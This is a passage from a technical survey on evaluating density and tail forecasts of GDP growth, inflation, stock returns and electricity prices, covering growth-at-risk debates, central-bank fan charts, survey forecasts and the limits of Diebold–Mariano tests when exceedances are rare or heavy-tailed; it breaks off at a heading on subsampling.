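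For their out-of-sample evaluation, they first estimated the model on data from 1973 to 1992 and then added one quarter at a time up to 2015. This gave 92 forecasts one quarter ahead and 89 four quarters ahead. They scored each forecast by its density at the outcome, so higher scores were better. The model with financial conditions often scored higher than a model with current growth alone and rarely scored lower. They showed this with graphs and reported no test of the difference.

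Adrian and colleagues also emphasise that quantiles estimated in real time were almost identical to those estimated from the full sample, even though the early estimates could not use the 2008 crisis. They used revised data, so "real time" refers only to the estimation. The similarity shows that the estimates were stable, but their accuracy has to be judged against outcomes. The 89 overlapping forecasts cover about 22 separate years, so about one of those years' outcomes would be expected to fall below a correct 5% quantile.

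Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, question whether the financial index adds anything to other available data. The index moves closely with monthly indicators of real activity, such as production and employment, so it may forecast better than current GDP growth simply because it reflects the state of the economy. They separated the data into a global factor, which captures what real and financial indicators have in common, and a financial factor, which captures the remaining financial information. They tested both factors on data for the US and 12 other advanced economies.

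The financial factor added little to out-of-sample forecasts of the growth distribution. The mean was estimated with some precision, but the time-varying spread and skewness were not. The conclusion held in a real-time exercise, where financial data should have an advantage because they arrive early, but business surveys arrive almost as early and contain much of the same information. Including individual credit spreads and credit volumes separately did not change the conclusion either. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues infer that markets do not anticipate recessions but price the risk only once they see it. During the lockdowns of early 2020, financial variables indicated the direction of growth sooner, but no model came close to predicting the size of the fall.

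The two studies partly answer different questions. A forecaster who has only GDP growth may well benefit from adding a financial index, while one who already follows dozens of monthly indicators may not. The studies disagree more directly about the shape of the distribution. Adrian and colleagues regard changes in the lower tail as a robust feature of the data, whereas Plagborg-Møller and colleagues think these changes are estimated too imprecisely to be useful for policy. The shortage of recessions weakens both positions, because a few good tail forecasts are unconvincing and a failure to find predictability is weak evidence that none exists.

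Even a policymaker who accepts the pessimistic view has reason to limit financial fragility. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues note that fragility probably makes recessions worse once they begin, whether or not it helps to predict their timing.

### Different densities with similar accuracy

Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared growth-at-risk forecasts for 24 OECD countries. One set came from quantile regressions on measures of downside risk, including the financial conditions index. The other came from GARCH models, which predict volatility from the past of growth itself. The simplest common version, GARCH(1,1), sets the next period's variance to

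σ²(t+1) = ω + a × e²(t) + b × σ²(t),

where e(t) is the latest forecast error. The two approaches performed similarly, and if anything GARCH(1,1) was more accurate.

A financial index therefore appears unnecessary for forecasts this good. However, the index and the GARCH model may capture the same changes in volatility. Adrian and colleagues added GARCH terms to their normal model of US growth and found that the GARCH effects disappeared once the model included economic and financial conditions. Similar performance is also to be expected when there are too few exceedances to separate the forecasts, even if one is better.

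Density forecasts with similar scores can also describe risk very differently. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, used the same quantile regressions as Adrian and colleagues but did not impose a skewed t-distribution. They estimated more quantiles and spread the probability evenly between each pair of neighbouring quantiles. For example, if the 20% and 25% quantiles are 1.0 and 1.5 percent growth, the density between them is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. They attached normal tails beyond the outermost quantiles.

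The resulting densities were as accurate as the originals or slightly more so. They still showed the lower tail moving with financial conditions, but in recessions they often had several peaks, which a skewed t-distribution cannot show because it has only one. The difference matters considerably to a policymaker. A single skewed peak suggests that growth will probably be somewhat weak and might be much worse, whereas two peaks suggest that the economy could have either of two outcomes, with little probability in between. The historical scores give little reason to prefer one account over the other.

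### Pooling countries with shared recessions

Plagborg-Møller and colleagues used 13 countries partly to have more than a few recessions in their sample. In principle, 20 separate annual forecasts for each of 24 countries would give 480 forecasts, and if the 10% quantiles were correct, we would expect 48 outcomes to fall below them. That is enough for the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test to work reasonably well if the outcomes are independent.

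Recessions often hit many countries at once. Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Density Aggregation*, call this tail dependence, meaning that when one country suffers a negative shock, others become more likely to suffer one too. Clark, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Growth-at-Risk Using a Multicountry Nonparametric Quantile Factor Model*, found that a common factor explained a large share of forecast error variance in most countries, especially during recessions.

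The cost of this dependence follows from the variance of an average. Suppose the score differences for N countries in the same period each have variance V, and any two have correlation c. Their average has variance

(V/N) × [1 + (N − 1)c],

so the N countries provide as much information as N/[1 + (N − 1)c] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 24 countries are equivalent to 7.3 independent countries. With a correlation of 0.3 they are equivalent to 3.0, and 13 countries would already be equivalent to 2.8. The effective number can never exceed 1/c, however many countries the evaluator adds.

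These correlations are hypothetical. The relevant correlation is between score differences, and it may be lower than the correlation between growth rates. It is also likely to be higher for tail scores in a global recession than in an ordinary year. An evaluator should therefore cluster the standard error by quarter. Treating countries as independent would count a single global crisis as a couple of dozen separate successes for the more cautious forecaster.

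Pooling still helps when recessions have domestic causes, because each recession then provides a new test of the model. It can also help to estimate the model's parameters, provided the relationship between growth and its predictors is similar across countries. Shared recessions may even make growth more predictable. *Foreign Vulnerabilities, Domestic Risks* (Lloyd, Manuel and Panchev, 2023) found in a panel of advanced economies that tighter foreign financial conditions worsened the lower tail of domestic growth, even after allowing for domestic conditions. Including foreign variables improved the estimates out of sample. But if this benefit comes from a few international crises, the number of countries again overstates the evidence.

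### PIT tests of macroeconomic models

Calibration tests evaluate each forecast on its own, so researchers have applied them to large sets of models. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, examined normal density forecasts one quarter and one year ahead. Some models used one economic predictor at a time, while others summarised many series in a few factors or used Bayesian methods to limit the influence of each series. Rossi and Sekhposyan also combined the forecasts of many models, weighting them either equally or by each model's estimated probability of being correct.

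The Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling and Berkowitz tests were used to check uniformity, and other tests to check for skewness and kurtosis, serial correlation and changes over time. Most models failed at least one of these tests. There was more evidence against uniformity for inflation than for growth. The PITs, and particularly their squares, were also more serially correlated for inflation. Such correlation suggests that the forecasts did not keep up with changes in volatility.

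The combined forecasts did best. The equal-weight average was fairly well calibrated for growth one year ahead, and the probability-weighted average for inflation one quarter ahead. Neither was calibrated in every respect. For growth one quarter ahead, a test of skewness and kurtosis rejected the equal-weight average.

Failing at least one test is weak evidence against a model, since even a correct forecaster would have a 26 percent chance of failing at least one of six independent tests at the 5 percent level. The tests also made no allowance for estimated parameters. But a combined forecast that passed may have done so because the tests had low power. Rossi and Sekhposyan did not compare the models' scores, so their results show which densities were compatible with the outcomes but not which were most informative.

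PITs and scores can lead to different conclusions about the same models. In the evaluation by Adrian and colleagues, the scores usually favoured the model with financial conditions over the model with current growth alone, but the PITs did not distinguish between them. Both models had the same fault, with the distribution of the PITs staying within the confidence bands at low quantiles but leaving them in the centre.

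In Mogliani and Odendahl's simulations, the regression of annual growth on its own past did slightly better than the copula method in PIT tests but scored clearly worse one year ahead. At two and three years the two scored about equally, because the recent quarterly information that the regression fails to use helps less as the horizon lengthens.

### Sixteen nowcasting models

Comparisons between complete models rarely show which of the better model's features improved its forecasts. García-Albán and González-Astudillo (2026), in *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models*, addressed this problem for nowcasts, which are estimates of a quarter's GDP growth made before the official figure is available. Their models summarise 25 US series with a common factor and have four optional features. The first, dynamic heterogeneity, lets each series respond to both the current and the previous value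 of the factor, so some series can lead the business cycle and others lag it. The second, stochastic volatility, lets the size of shocks change over time. The third lets long-run growth drift, and the fourth reduces the influence of extreme observations.

Including or omitting each of the four features gives 2⁴ = 16 models. For each feature, eight pairs of models differ only in that feature. García-Albán and González-Astudillo averaged the score differences over these eight pairs, so the estimated effect does not depend on a single choice of baseline. They evaluated nowcasts for the 40 quarters from 2015 to 2024 at seven horizons. Their bootstrap resampled quarters and kept each quarter's seven nowcasts together because they concern the same outcome. Treating the 280 results as independent would have greatly exaggerated the precision.

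Dynamic heterogeneity was the most useful feature. It reduced squared errors by 16.8 percent, the CRPS by 7.6 percent and the 90% quantile score by 6.2 percent. Stochastic volatility tended to improve density and tail forecasts, mainly before the pandemic, but the evidence for this was weaker. Letting long-run growth drift reduced squared errors by 13.3 percent, though with considerable uncertainty, but made the lower-tail quantile scores 3 to 4 percent worse. A researcher who judged this feature only by its point forecasts might have adopted it and worsened the estimates of recession risk.

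The adjustment for extreme observations had the largest apparent tail effect, an improvement of more than 20 percent in the upper-tail quantile scores. The estimate was too imprecise to establish any benefit, and after the pandemic the adjustment made those scores worse. In 40 quarters, only about four outcomes should exceed a correct 90% quantile, and the rebound in the third quarter of 2020 was far larger than any other, so the apparent gain may come largely from that quarter. Averaging over eight pairs of models reduces the effect of arbitrary modelling choices but does not increase the number of outcomes.

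No feature had a precisely estimated benefit for the lower tail over the full period. The only clear overall quantile-score result was for the upper tail.

### Disagreement in the Federal Reserve's minutes

Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, asked whether discussions in the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee help to predict the distribution of US growth. Their main measure is an existing index of hidden dissent, meaning disagreement that appears in the committee's minutes but not in the vote. The index is based on scores from a deep-learning model trained on the language of formal dissents. The committee publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting.

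Ortiz and Rodrigo added this index to quantile regressions that already included current growth and 123 economic and financial series. The regressions predicted average growth over the next four quarters at 19 quantile levels, from 5 to 95 percent. The evaluation covered 70 overlapping periods ending between late 2008 and early 2026. The table shows the percentage reduction in quantile scores, where a negative number means the score got worse.

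| Addition to the model | 5–25% levels | 30–70% levels | 75–95% levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dissent | 0.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Hidden dissent, with financial conditions already included | 4.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Financial conditions | 16.1 | −3.9 | −2.7 | 0.7 |

The index mainly improved forecasts of ordinary growth. With financial conditions in the model, it also improved forecasts at the lower quantile levels as a group, but most of this gain was at the 20 and 25% levels. The forecast became 1.3 percent worse at the 5% level and 1.4 percent better at the 10% level, but neither change is distinguishable from zero.

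Ortiz and Rodrigo interpret the index as a signal that shifts the centre of the distribution, because high disagreement tends to precede growth above what the public data imply. They argue that such a signal should help in the centre and not in the tails. But if the whole distribution shifts, forecasts of the tails should improve too. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the correct quantile at level α has an expected score of σφ(z), where z is the standard normal quantile at that level. A small error of δ standard deviations in the forecast's centre raises the expected score by about ½δ²σφ(z), which is a proportional loss of about ½δ² at every level.

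The shift is nevertheless harder to detect in the tail. At the 5% level, the difference between the two forecasts' scores is noisier relative to its mean, so a test needs nearly three times as many forecasts as at the median to have the same power. Ortiz and Rodrigo estimate that their 70 overlapping periods are worth about 20 independent observations. On average, one of those 20 would fall below a correct 5% quantile and five would fall below a correct 25% quantile. The lack of a gain in the far tail may mean that disagreement does not help predict severe recessions, or it may only reflect how few such outcomes there are.

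Ortiz and Rodrigo chose two main tests before producing any forecasts, which is an unusual safeguard against selective reporting. One tested hidden dissent at all levels, and the other tested it at the lower levels with financial conditions included. After adjusting for the number of signals they tried, they obtained p-values of 0.048 and 0.045. They estimated the long-run variance with three lags, which understates the standard error if score differences are as correlated as overlapping four-quarter errors. In that case the correct p-values would be about 0.15. Score differences may be less correlated than this, but the p-values are close enough to the 0.05 threshold for the correlation to matter.

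The gain survived when revised data was replaced with the figures available at the time. It almost vanished when the coefficient on hidden dissent was penalised as heavily as those on the 123 other series. The paper attributes this to the strength of the penalty, which shrank the coefficient in the centre of the distribution to less than a thousandth of its original size. The prediction that the index would help most in seven periods of stress, selected in advance, also failed. The overall gain was 3.7 percent in those periods and 5.3 percent outside them, an insignificant difference.

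The results for financial conditions also support Adrian and colleagues more than their critics in the growth-at-risk dispute, because the index reduced lower-tail scores by 16 percent even though the model already contained 123 public series. But it worsened forecasts in the centre and upper part of the distribution, so the overall improvement was less than 1 percent. The evaluation begins in the financial crisis, when a measure of financial stress should be most useful, so a few quarters could again account for much of the lower-tail gain.

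## Densities published by surveys and central banks

Good results from published density forecasts are harder to attribute to hindsight than good results from a model tested on past data. A researcher running such a test already knows about the financial crisis and the pandemic, and can keep trying versions of the model until one performs well in both. A density forecast published in 2007 was based only on the data available then, and nobody can adjust it now.

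Evaluators still choose the sample and the estimate of the outcome after the event. For example, *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) compares point forecasts of US inflation from two surveys over 154 quarters ending in 2020, which leaves out the surge that followed. Coroneo and colleagues show that the estimate of euro-area growth for the third quarter of 2002 rose from 0.83 percent when first released to 1.24 percent in the data available in early 2019.

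The forecasters also change from round to round. The European Central Bank (ECB) has run its Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter since 1999. An average round has 58 respondents, and no forecaster has answered every round, according to *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF* (Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues). More than 130 have taken part at some point. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the survey's combined density can shift without any economic news, because it is the average of the densities submitted in each round. Suppose nine forecasters expect inflation of 2 percent and a tenth expects 4 percent, each with a normal density and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average density has a standard deviation of 0.78. If the tenth forecaster skips the next round, that standard deviation falls to 0.5, even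 though no forecaster has become more certain.

### Scoring probabilities in bins

Respondents to the ECB survey don't report a continuous density. They give a probability for each of a set of ranges, or bins, such as inflation between 1.5 and 1.9 percent. Let f(k) be the probability for bin k, and let y(k) be 1 if the outcome falls in that bin and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is

Σ (y(k) − f(k))².

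The ranked probability score replaces both quantities with their running totals, F(k) and Y(k):

Σ (Y(k) − F(k))².

Suppose two forecasters each put 50 percent on the bin where inflation lands. The first puts the remaining 50 percent one bin higher, and the second puts it two bins higher. Both have a Brier score of 0.5, but their ranked probability scores are 0.25 and 0.5, because the ranked score, like the CRPS and unlike the Brier score, penalizes probability less when it is closer to the outcome.

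Both scores are proper, and unlike the log score, both stay finite when the outcome lands in a bin with zero probability. Their weakness is in the open-ended bins at the top and bottom. In early 2016 the highest inflation bin started at 4 percent, so a forecaster would get the same score whether inflation turned out to be 4.1 percent or 10 percent.

### The ECB survey against simple benchmarks

Coroneo and colleagues scored the survey's average densities for unemployment, GDP growth and inflation in 80 rounds from 2000 to 2019. They measured the one-year and two-year horizons from the latest published figure. In January 2016 the latest growth figure was for the third quarter of 2015, so the one-year forecast was for a quarter ending about eight months later.

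They compared the survey with five benchmarks:

- a uniform distribution over the historical range
- a normal distribution with the historical mean and variance
- a normal distribution centred on the latest figure
- the same with a trend added
- the survey's own density from the previous round

The benchmarks use the data available at each deadline, except in the first year, when they had to use figures from January 2001. The table shows how many of the five benchmarks the survey beat on the ranked probability score, in one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. Fixed-smoothing methods raise the critical value from 1.645 to about 1.87.

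| Forecast | Newey–West, ordinary | Newey–West, fixed-b | Longest cycles, ordinary | Longest cycles, fixed-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, one year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GDP growth, one year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Inflation, one year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unemployment, two years | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| GDP growth, two years | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inflation, two years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The survey's success with unemployment one year ahead holds whichever test is used, but its apparent success two years ahead depends partly on that choice. The evidence of success with growth two years ahead nearly disappears when the test changes. The weak results for inflation may be a poor measure of the forecasters' skill. In the 2019 version of their paper, Coroneo and colleagues argue that professionals have little room to beat a simple rule when inflation and expectations both stay close to the central bank's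 target.

They also tested whether mixing the survey's densities with a benchmark would improve them. Let e₁ and e₂ be the vectors of gaps y(k) − f(k) for the survey and the benchmark. If the benchmark gets weight λ, the combined gap is e₁ − λ(e₁ − e₂), and at λ = 0 the expected Brier score changes at the rate −2E[e₁′(e₁ − e₂)]. If that expectation is positive, a small weight on the benchmark improves the expected score. The same test with the ranked score, which uses cumulative gaps, supported mixing some of the uniform or historical normal distribution into the two-year growth forecasts. Both benchmarks are wide, so the survey's densities were probably too narrow.

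The survey did better in the second half of the record. For growth one year ahead, it beat only its own previous round in 2000–2009 but all five benchmarks in 2010–2019. Coroneo and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have changed their practice after the financial crisis. But the first half includes the recession of 2008–09, and a single recession can shrink the average advantage and raise its standard error. Testing each half separately also doesn't establish whether the two differ. With only 40 forecasts, even the better critical values are imperfect. In simulations with dependence reaching six periods, slightly less than the overlap in two-year forecasts, the fixed-b test rejected a true hypothesis 11 percent of the time.

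### Fixed events and fixed horizons

Many surveys ask about a calendar year, and economists call the answers fixed-event forecasts because the target stays the same while the horizon shrinks. In the first quarter of 2022, respondents expected euro-area inflation of 3.0 percent for that year, up from 1.9 percent one round earlier (ECB, 2022). The figure rose to 6.0 percent in the ECB's second-quarter report and 8.3 percent in its fourth-quarter report, when most of the year's price data were out. An evaluator who pools these forecasts mixes hard forecasts with easy ones, and all four rounds in a year share a single outcome.

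Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, worked with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks each quarter about the current calendar year and the next. They wanted a density for growth over a constant four quarters, so they mixed the two:

F(y) = w(q)F₀(y) + (1 − w(q))F₁(y),

where F₀ is the distribution for the current year, F₁ the one for next year, and q the quarter of the survey. An older rule sets the weights by how much each year overlaps with the four quarters, which gives w = 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 as the year passes. The authors instead chose the weights that bring the PITs of past combined forecasts closest to uniform, measured by the Anderson–Darling distance over 60 quarters. To spare the short record, they set w(q) = exp(θ₁q + θ₂q²), which has two parameters instead of four, and did not let the weight rise during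 the year.

The method doesn't require the current-year or next-year densities to be calibrated, or even to concern the same measure of growth. For inflation, the next-year densities were so poorly calibrated that the current-year densities got almost all the weight.

The evaluation covered 90 outcomes, from the third quarter of 1998 to the end of 2020. Uniformity tests did not reject the combined densities. For growth, the p-values were 0.54 and 0.46 with normal distributions fitted to the survey's bins. Yet these densities' 90 percent intervals contained only 77 percent of outcomes, leaving 21 outside instead of the expected nine. If those 21 were split evenly between the two tails, the PITs' distribution function would differ from the uniform by 0.067 at each end of the interval. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reject only if the gap reached 0.143, even with independent forecasts. The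 pandemic doesn't explain the shortfall, because only three target quarters came after it began. Even if all three fell outside, dropping them would raise coverage only to 79 percent.

The combined growth density had better PITs than a normal density whose width came from past survey errors, but not a clearly better score. Uniformity tests rejected the normal density at the 10 percent level, yet its average CRPS was 0.91, against 0.92 for the combined density. The combined density did score better on the left-tail QW-CRPS, with a p-value of 0.01, but Ganics and colleagues used ordinary critical values and a variance estimate with one lag.

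### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts since the 1990s. These show the density at each horizon as shaded bands around a central path. The densities are two-piece normals, which join halves of two normal distributions with different spreads, so they can show more risk on one side of the path than the other. According to the Bank's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, chose the centre, width and skew by judgement, and outcomes should fall inside the whole fan 90% of the time.

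Early evaluators disagreed about these densities. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* found the current-quarter forecasts well calibrated and the one-year-ahead forecasts less so, and an earlier version concluded that the fans widened too quickly. *Evaluating the Bank of England Density Forecasts of Inflation* (Clements, 2004) applied PIT tests and also checked the probabilities of the inflation ranges relevant to the committee's remit. Grob and colleagues list it among studies that found systematic miscalibration, and contrast it with a more favourable assessment by Bank staff in 2005. The committee had produced fewer than 30 quarterly forecasts by 2004, so even having no outcomes outside the 90 percent band would have been weak evidence that the fans were too wide.

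*Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* turned the Bank's fan charts into probabilities that inflation would exceed its target and that growth would exceed 2.5 percent. It measured the calibration of these probabilities and their resolution (also called discrimination), which is whether the event happens more often when the stated probability is high. Low resolution for inflation need not mean poor forecasting, because a central bank that foresees inflation above target will act to prevent it.

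Data revisions again complicate the evaluation of growth forecasts. *The GDP fan charts* reported faults at short horizons, but its conclusions about longer horizons depended partly on which estimate of GDP it used. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) likewise found that the Bank's growth forecasts look better against first releases than against later figures.

### Verdicts that include the inflation surge

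In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) evaluated the Bank's fan charts from 2004 to early 2025, using three versions of a PIT test that covers several horizons jointly. The inflation fan charts passed all three, even though UK inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. The GDP fan charts passed only the version that gives most weight to short horizons.

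Suppose that 77 of 85 quarterly PITs are evenly spread and the other eight, all from the surge, are close to 1. The largest gap between the PITs' distribution function and the uniform one is then 8/85, or 0.094. The fan chart passes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which rejects uniformity only if the gap exceeds 0.148. But it fails a test that counts outcomes above the 95% quantile, because there would be about 12 instead of the expected four. If the outcomes were independent, that would happen in about one record in a thousand, but eight of the 12 belong to one episode, so they are not independent.

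Extreme outcomes can also hide an earlier fault. If a fan is much too wide and only one of the first 77 quarterly outcomes falls outside its 90 percent band, an evaluator who stops there will reject it. If the next eight outcomes, from the surge, all fall outside, the total is nine of 85, or 11 percent. That is close to the expected 10 percent, even though the fan was too wide for 19 years and then far too narrow for two. Grob and colleagues likewise found that the failures of their own inflation models clustered in episodes such as the post-pandemic surge.

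The errors in the ECB survey's point forecasts have also alternated in sign. Inflation tended to exceed the forecasts in the survey's first decade and fall below them in the second, then exceeded them by a wide margin from 2020 to 2022. Respondents widened their densities after each shock. The average standard deviation for longer-term inflation rose from about 0.5 percentage points before 2009 to almost 0.7 in the following decade and about 0.8 since 2020. But Allayioti and colleagues conclude that outcomes still fall in the tails too often.

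Comparisons with other forecasts are less sensitive to a shock that nobody foresaw. The Bank of England found that its forecasts became less accurate after 2020, as did those of outside forecasters and statistical models. It also found that none of these alternatives would have done better over the past decade. It estimated that energy prices account for about half of the peak inflation error and other global factors for most of the rest.

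Aikman and colleagues compared the committee's fan charts with quantile regressions. The fan charts were more accurate for inflation at most horizons, while the regressions did better in the tails of GDP growth one to three years ahead. The regressions' advantage is doubtful, because the figures for the two tails together lie between −1.0 and −1.3. These appear to be test statistics, and if so they are not significant. The regressions also had the benefit of hindsight, which the committee lacked when it published its fan charts. The researchers searched for the predictors with the lowest CRPS and chose the dates of a pandemic adjustment, 2020 to 2022, afterwards.

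In a 2024 review for the Bank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke criticised fan charts as hard to interpret and recommended more use of scenarios, as Adrian and colleagues recount. The Bank's published forecast used to represent the committee's best collective judgement, but it is now a baseline that a majority of members consider reasonable. Its future errors will therefore come from a different kind of forecast and cannot simply be added to the existing record.

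## Daily market and electricity forecasts: what longer records settle

With 20 years of daily data, a researcher can run the Diebold–Mariano test on a single year and then check whether the model it favoured was also better over all the other days. Coelho did this with daily returns on seven stock indices, including the S&P 500, the FTSE 100 and the Nikkei 225, from January 2000 to September 2026.

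### One-year windows of stock returns

Coelho used six standard models to forecast each day's value-at-risk and expected shortfall at the 2.5 and 1 percent levels. Two calculate both measures directly from the last 250 or 500 returns. The other four estimate current volatility first, and differ in how they estimate it or in the shape of the distribution. Coelho compared all 15 pairs of models for each index using a joint score for value-at-risk and expected shortfall, first in separate windows of 250 days, the length that bank regulators use, and then over the full evaluation periods of 3,638 to 5,541 days.

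At the 2.5% level, the median window had nine days on which the return fell below at least one of the two value-at-risk forecasts. A single correct forecast would be expected to have about six exceedances in 250 days. About the same number is expected for a 10% quantile in a typical macroeconomic record of about 60 quarterly forecasts.

The test was significant in 18 percent of the 2,130 window comparisons. Of these, 73 percent favoured the less conservative model, the one that forecast smaller expected shortfall losses. The ranking on the remaining days contradicted 18.4 percent of the results favouring the less conservative model (about 51 of 277), but only 6.9 percent of those favouring the more conservative one (about 7 of 102).

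These results are far from independent, because the 15 pairs for an index share the same returns and a crisis hits several indices at once. Coelho therefore resampled whole calendar years. The 95 percent interval for the gap between the two contradiction rates runs from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points, so the asymmetry is fairly clear. At the 1 percent level, the rates were 21.1 and 10.5 percent and the interval runs from 0.0 to 18.9 points, so the asymmetry is borderline.

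A contradiction is not necessarily an error in the test. A model based on past returns can remain too conservative for a year or more after a crisis, and a less conservative rival may be better in that year even if it is worse over two decades. But the bootstrap-t test, which allows for skewness, gave more balanced results on the same windows. It found significant differences about as often, but only 51 percent of them favoured the less conservative model at the 2.5 percent level. The contradiction rates moved closer together, to 12.9 and 9.5 percent. Much of the original imbalance therefore came from the normal critical values.

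The full periods contain a median of 203 exceedances per pair at the 2.5 percent level and 104 at the 1 percent level. The ordinary test found a significant difference between the models in 77 and 71 percent of pairs, respectively. At the 1 percent level, only 51 percent of these significant results favoured the less conservative model, compared with 80 percent in the one-year windows. At the 2.5 percent level, the share fell only from 73 to 67 percent, so the less conservative models often did have better scores at that level.

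Even many years of daily data are not enough for some comparisons. When Bauer simulated returns with changing volatility, the test had only 8.6 percent power with 2,500 forecasts of the 1% quantile against a forecaster who knew the volatility but wrongly assumed a normal distribution. Coelho's models are easier to tell apart because they often differ in volatility too.

### Interval forecasts on seven data sets

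Coelho's other application uses interval forecasts of seven public series, including hourly German electricity prices, the oil temperature of an electricity transformer, road traffic and a daily exchange rate. Six methods widen or narrow their intervals in response to recent errors. All six use the same point forecast and the same estimate of spread, so they differ mainly in how they follow the tails. Most evaluation periods contain more than 10,000 forecasts.

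The table covers 105 comparisons at each coverage level. A miss is an outcome outside at least one of the two intervals. For the last two columns, Coelho ran the test on the first half of each record and checked whether the method it favoured also had the better average score in the second half.

| Coverage | Misses, median pair | Separated by Diebold–Mariano | Separated by confidence sequence | Significant in first half | Same sign in second half |
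|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,905 | 82% | 70% | 72 | 100% |
| 90% | 1,982 | 67% | 48% | 66 | 97% |
| 95% | 978 | 65% | 39% | 59 | 95% |
| 99% | 179 | 54% | 18% | 49 | 90% |

With thousands of misses, the Diebold–Mariano test separated most pairs, and none of its first-half results conflicted with the second half. At 99 percent coverage, five of its 49 first-half results had the wrong sign. The confidence sequence, which is valid at every sample size, gave only 15 first-half results at that coverage, all consistent with the second half. This check somewhat favors both procedures because Coelho chose each method's settings by its score over the whole period.

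The methods became harder to separate at higher coverage because misses became rarer, as Coelho's theory predicts. The distance between forecasts did not shrink, and the median score difference, relative to the distance between the intervals' ends, was 0.35 at 80 percent coverage and 0.50 at 99 percent.

### Electricity prices and price spikes

A year of hourly prices can establish which of two forecasts has the better CRPS, but it may contain only a few episodes of extreme prices. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) evaluated 8,759 hourly forecasts of British day-ahead prices for 2025. A single auction sets all the hourly prices for a day, so they added up the scores within each day and tested the 365 daily totals.

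A neural network had an average CRPS of 5.59 pounds per megawatt-hour. A quantile regression forest, which builds its distribution from prices observed over the previous year, averaged 5.85. The difference was not significant (p = 0.19). A weighted combination of these two forecasts and a standard benchmark scored 5.14, significantly better than any of the three alone.

The network and the forest differed much more in the 52 hours when the price exceeded £200. The network's 90 percent intervals contained 12 percent of these prices and the forest's contained 71 percent. Agrawal and O'Sullivan fixed the £200 threshold before looking at the test year, but they selected the hours by their actual prices, which leads to the forecaster's dilemma. Correct 90 percent intervals would leave about 438 of the 8,759 prices above their upper ends. The network's intervals left about 412 above, so they could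 miss 46 of the 52 spikes and still be calibrated on average.

The quantile scores use every hour and give a fairer comparison. At the 95 percent level the forest scored 1.22, 12 percent better than the network's 1.39. In the lower tail they were nearly equal, with QS(10%) at 1.94 for the forest and 1.91 for the network. The forest may do better with spikes because it can reproduce those of the past year, although it cannot forecast a price higher than any in its training data. However, the tests compare only CRPS, not the quantile scores, and high prices were concentrated in a few episodes, mainly in January.

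Longer records give firmer results for whole distributions. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, compared eleven models over the five years from 2021 to 2025 in Germany, Poland and Spain. Nine were general-purpose models pretrained on large datasets, and two were specialised benchmarks. Only the TabPFN family, designed for data in tables, had a significantly better CRPS than both benchmarks in all three countries. Yet one of the benchmarks earned more in a simulation of battery trading when the trader tolerated little risk, so better average accuracy did not guarantee a more useful forecast for cautious decisions.

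### Score differences with infinite variance

More data eventually provide enough exceedances, but they cannot make the usual test valid if the score differences have infinite variance. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) study this case in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*. They describe the tails by an index κ, where the probability of a value exceeding x in size falls roughly in proportion to x^(−κ). If κ is 1.5, doubling x makes such values 2.8 times rarer but their squares four times as large. Each doubling therefore adds more to the variance than the last, which makes the variance infinite. This happens whenever κ is below 2, while the mean is finite as long as κ is above 1.

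Squared errors are especially prone to this problem because squaring halves the tail index, so forecast errors with an index of 3 have squares with an index of 1.5. Quantile scores can also be affected. The score difference on any one day cannot exceed the distance between the two forecast quantiles, but that distance can itself be heavy-tailed. When volatility jumps in a currency crisis, for example, the quantile from a GARCH model moves far from one based on the past year's returns.

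The typical error in the average of n heavy-tailed score differences shrinks at the rate n^(1/κ − 1) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving it takes four times as many observations if the variance is finite, eight times as many if κ is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many if κ is 1.1.

A few enormous values dominate both the average and its estimated standard error. Frederiksen and colleagues prove that the Diebold–Mariano statistic still has a limiting distribution, but it is not normal. For independent score differences with a true mean of zero, the mean of the limiting distribution is

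(p₊ − p₋) × Γ((1 − κ)/2) / (√π Γ(1 − κ/2)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of extreme values that are positive and negative, and Γ is the gamma function. With symmetric tails the mean is zero and the variance is 1, as for a standard normal variable. If 90 percent of the extremes are positive, the mean is −0.6 when κ is 1.5 and −4.7 when κ is 1.1, far beyond the critical value of −1.96. The sign is negative because most records contain too few of the huge positive values to balance the many small negative ones. Scarce exceedances cause the same kind of error, but here it persists at any sample size, since a longer record always leaves still larger values unobserved.

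### Subsampling

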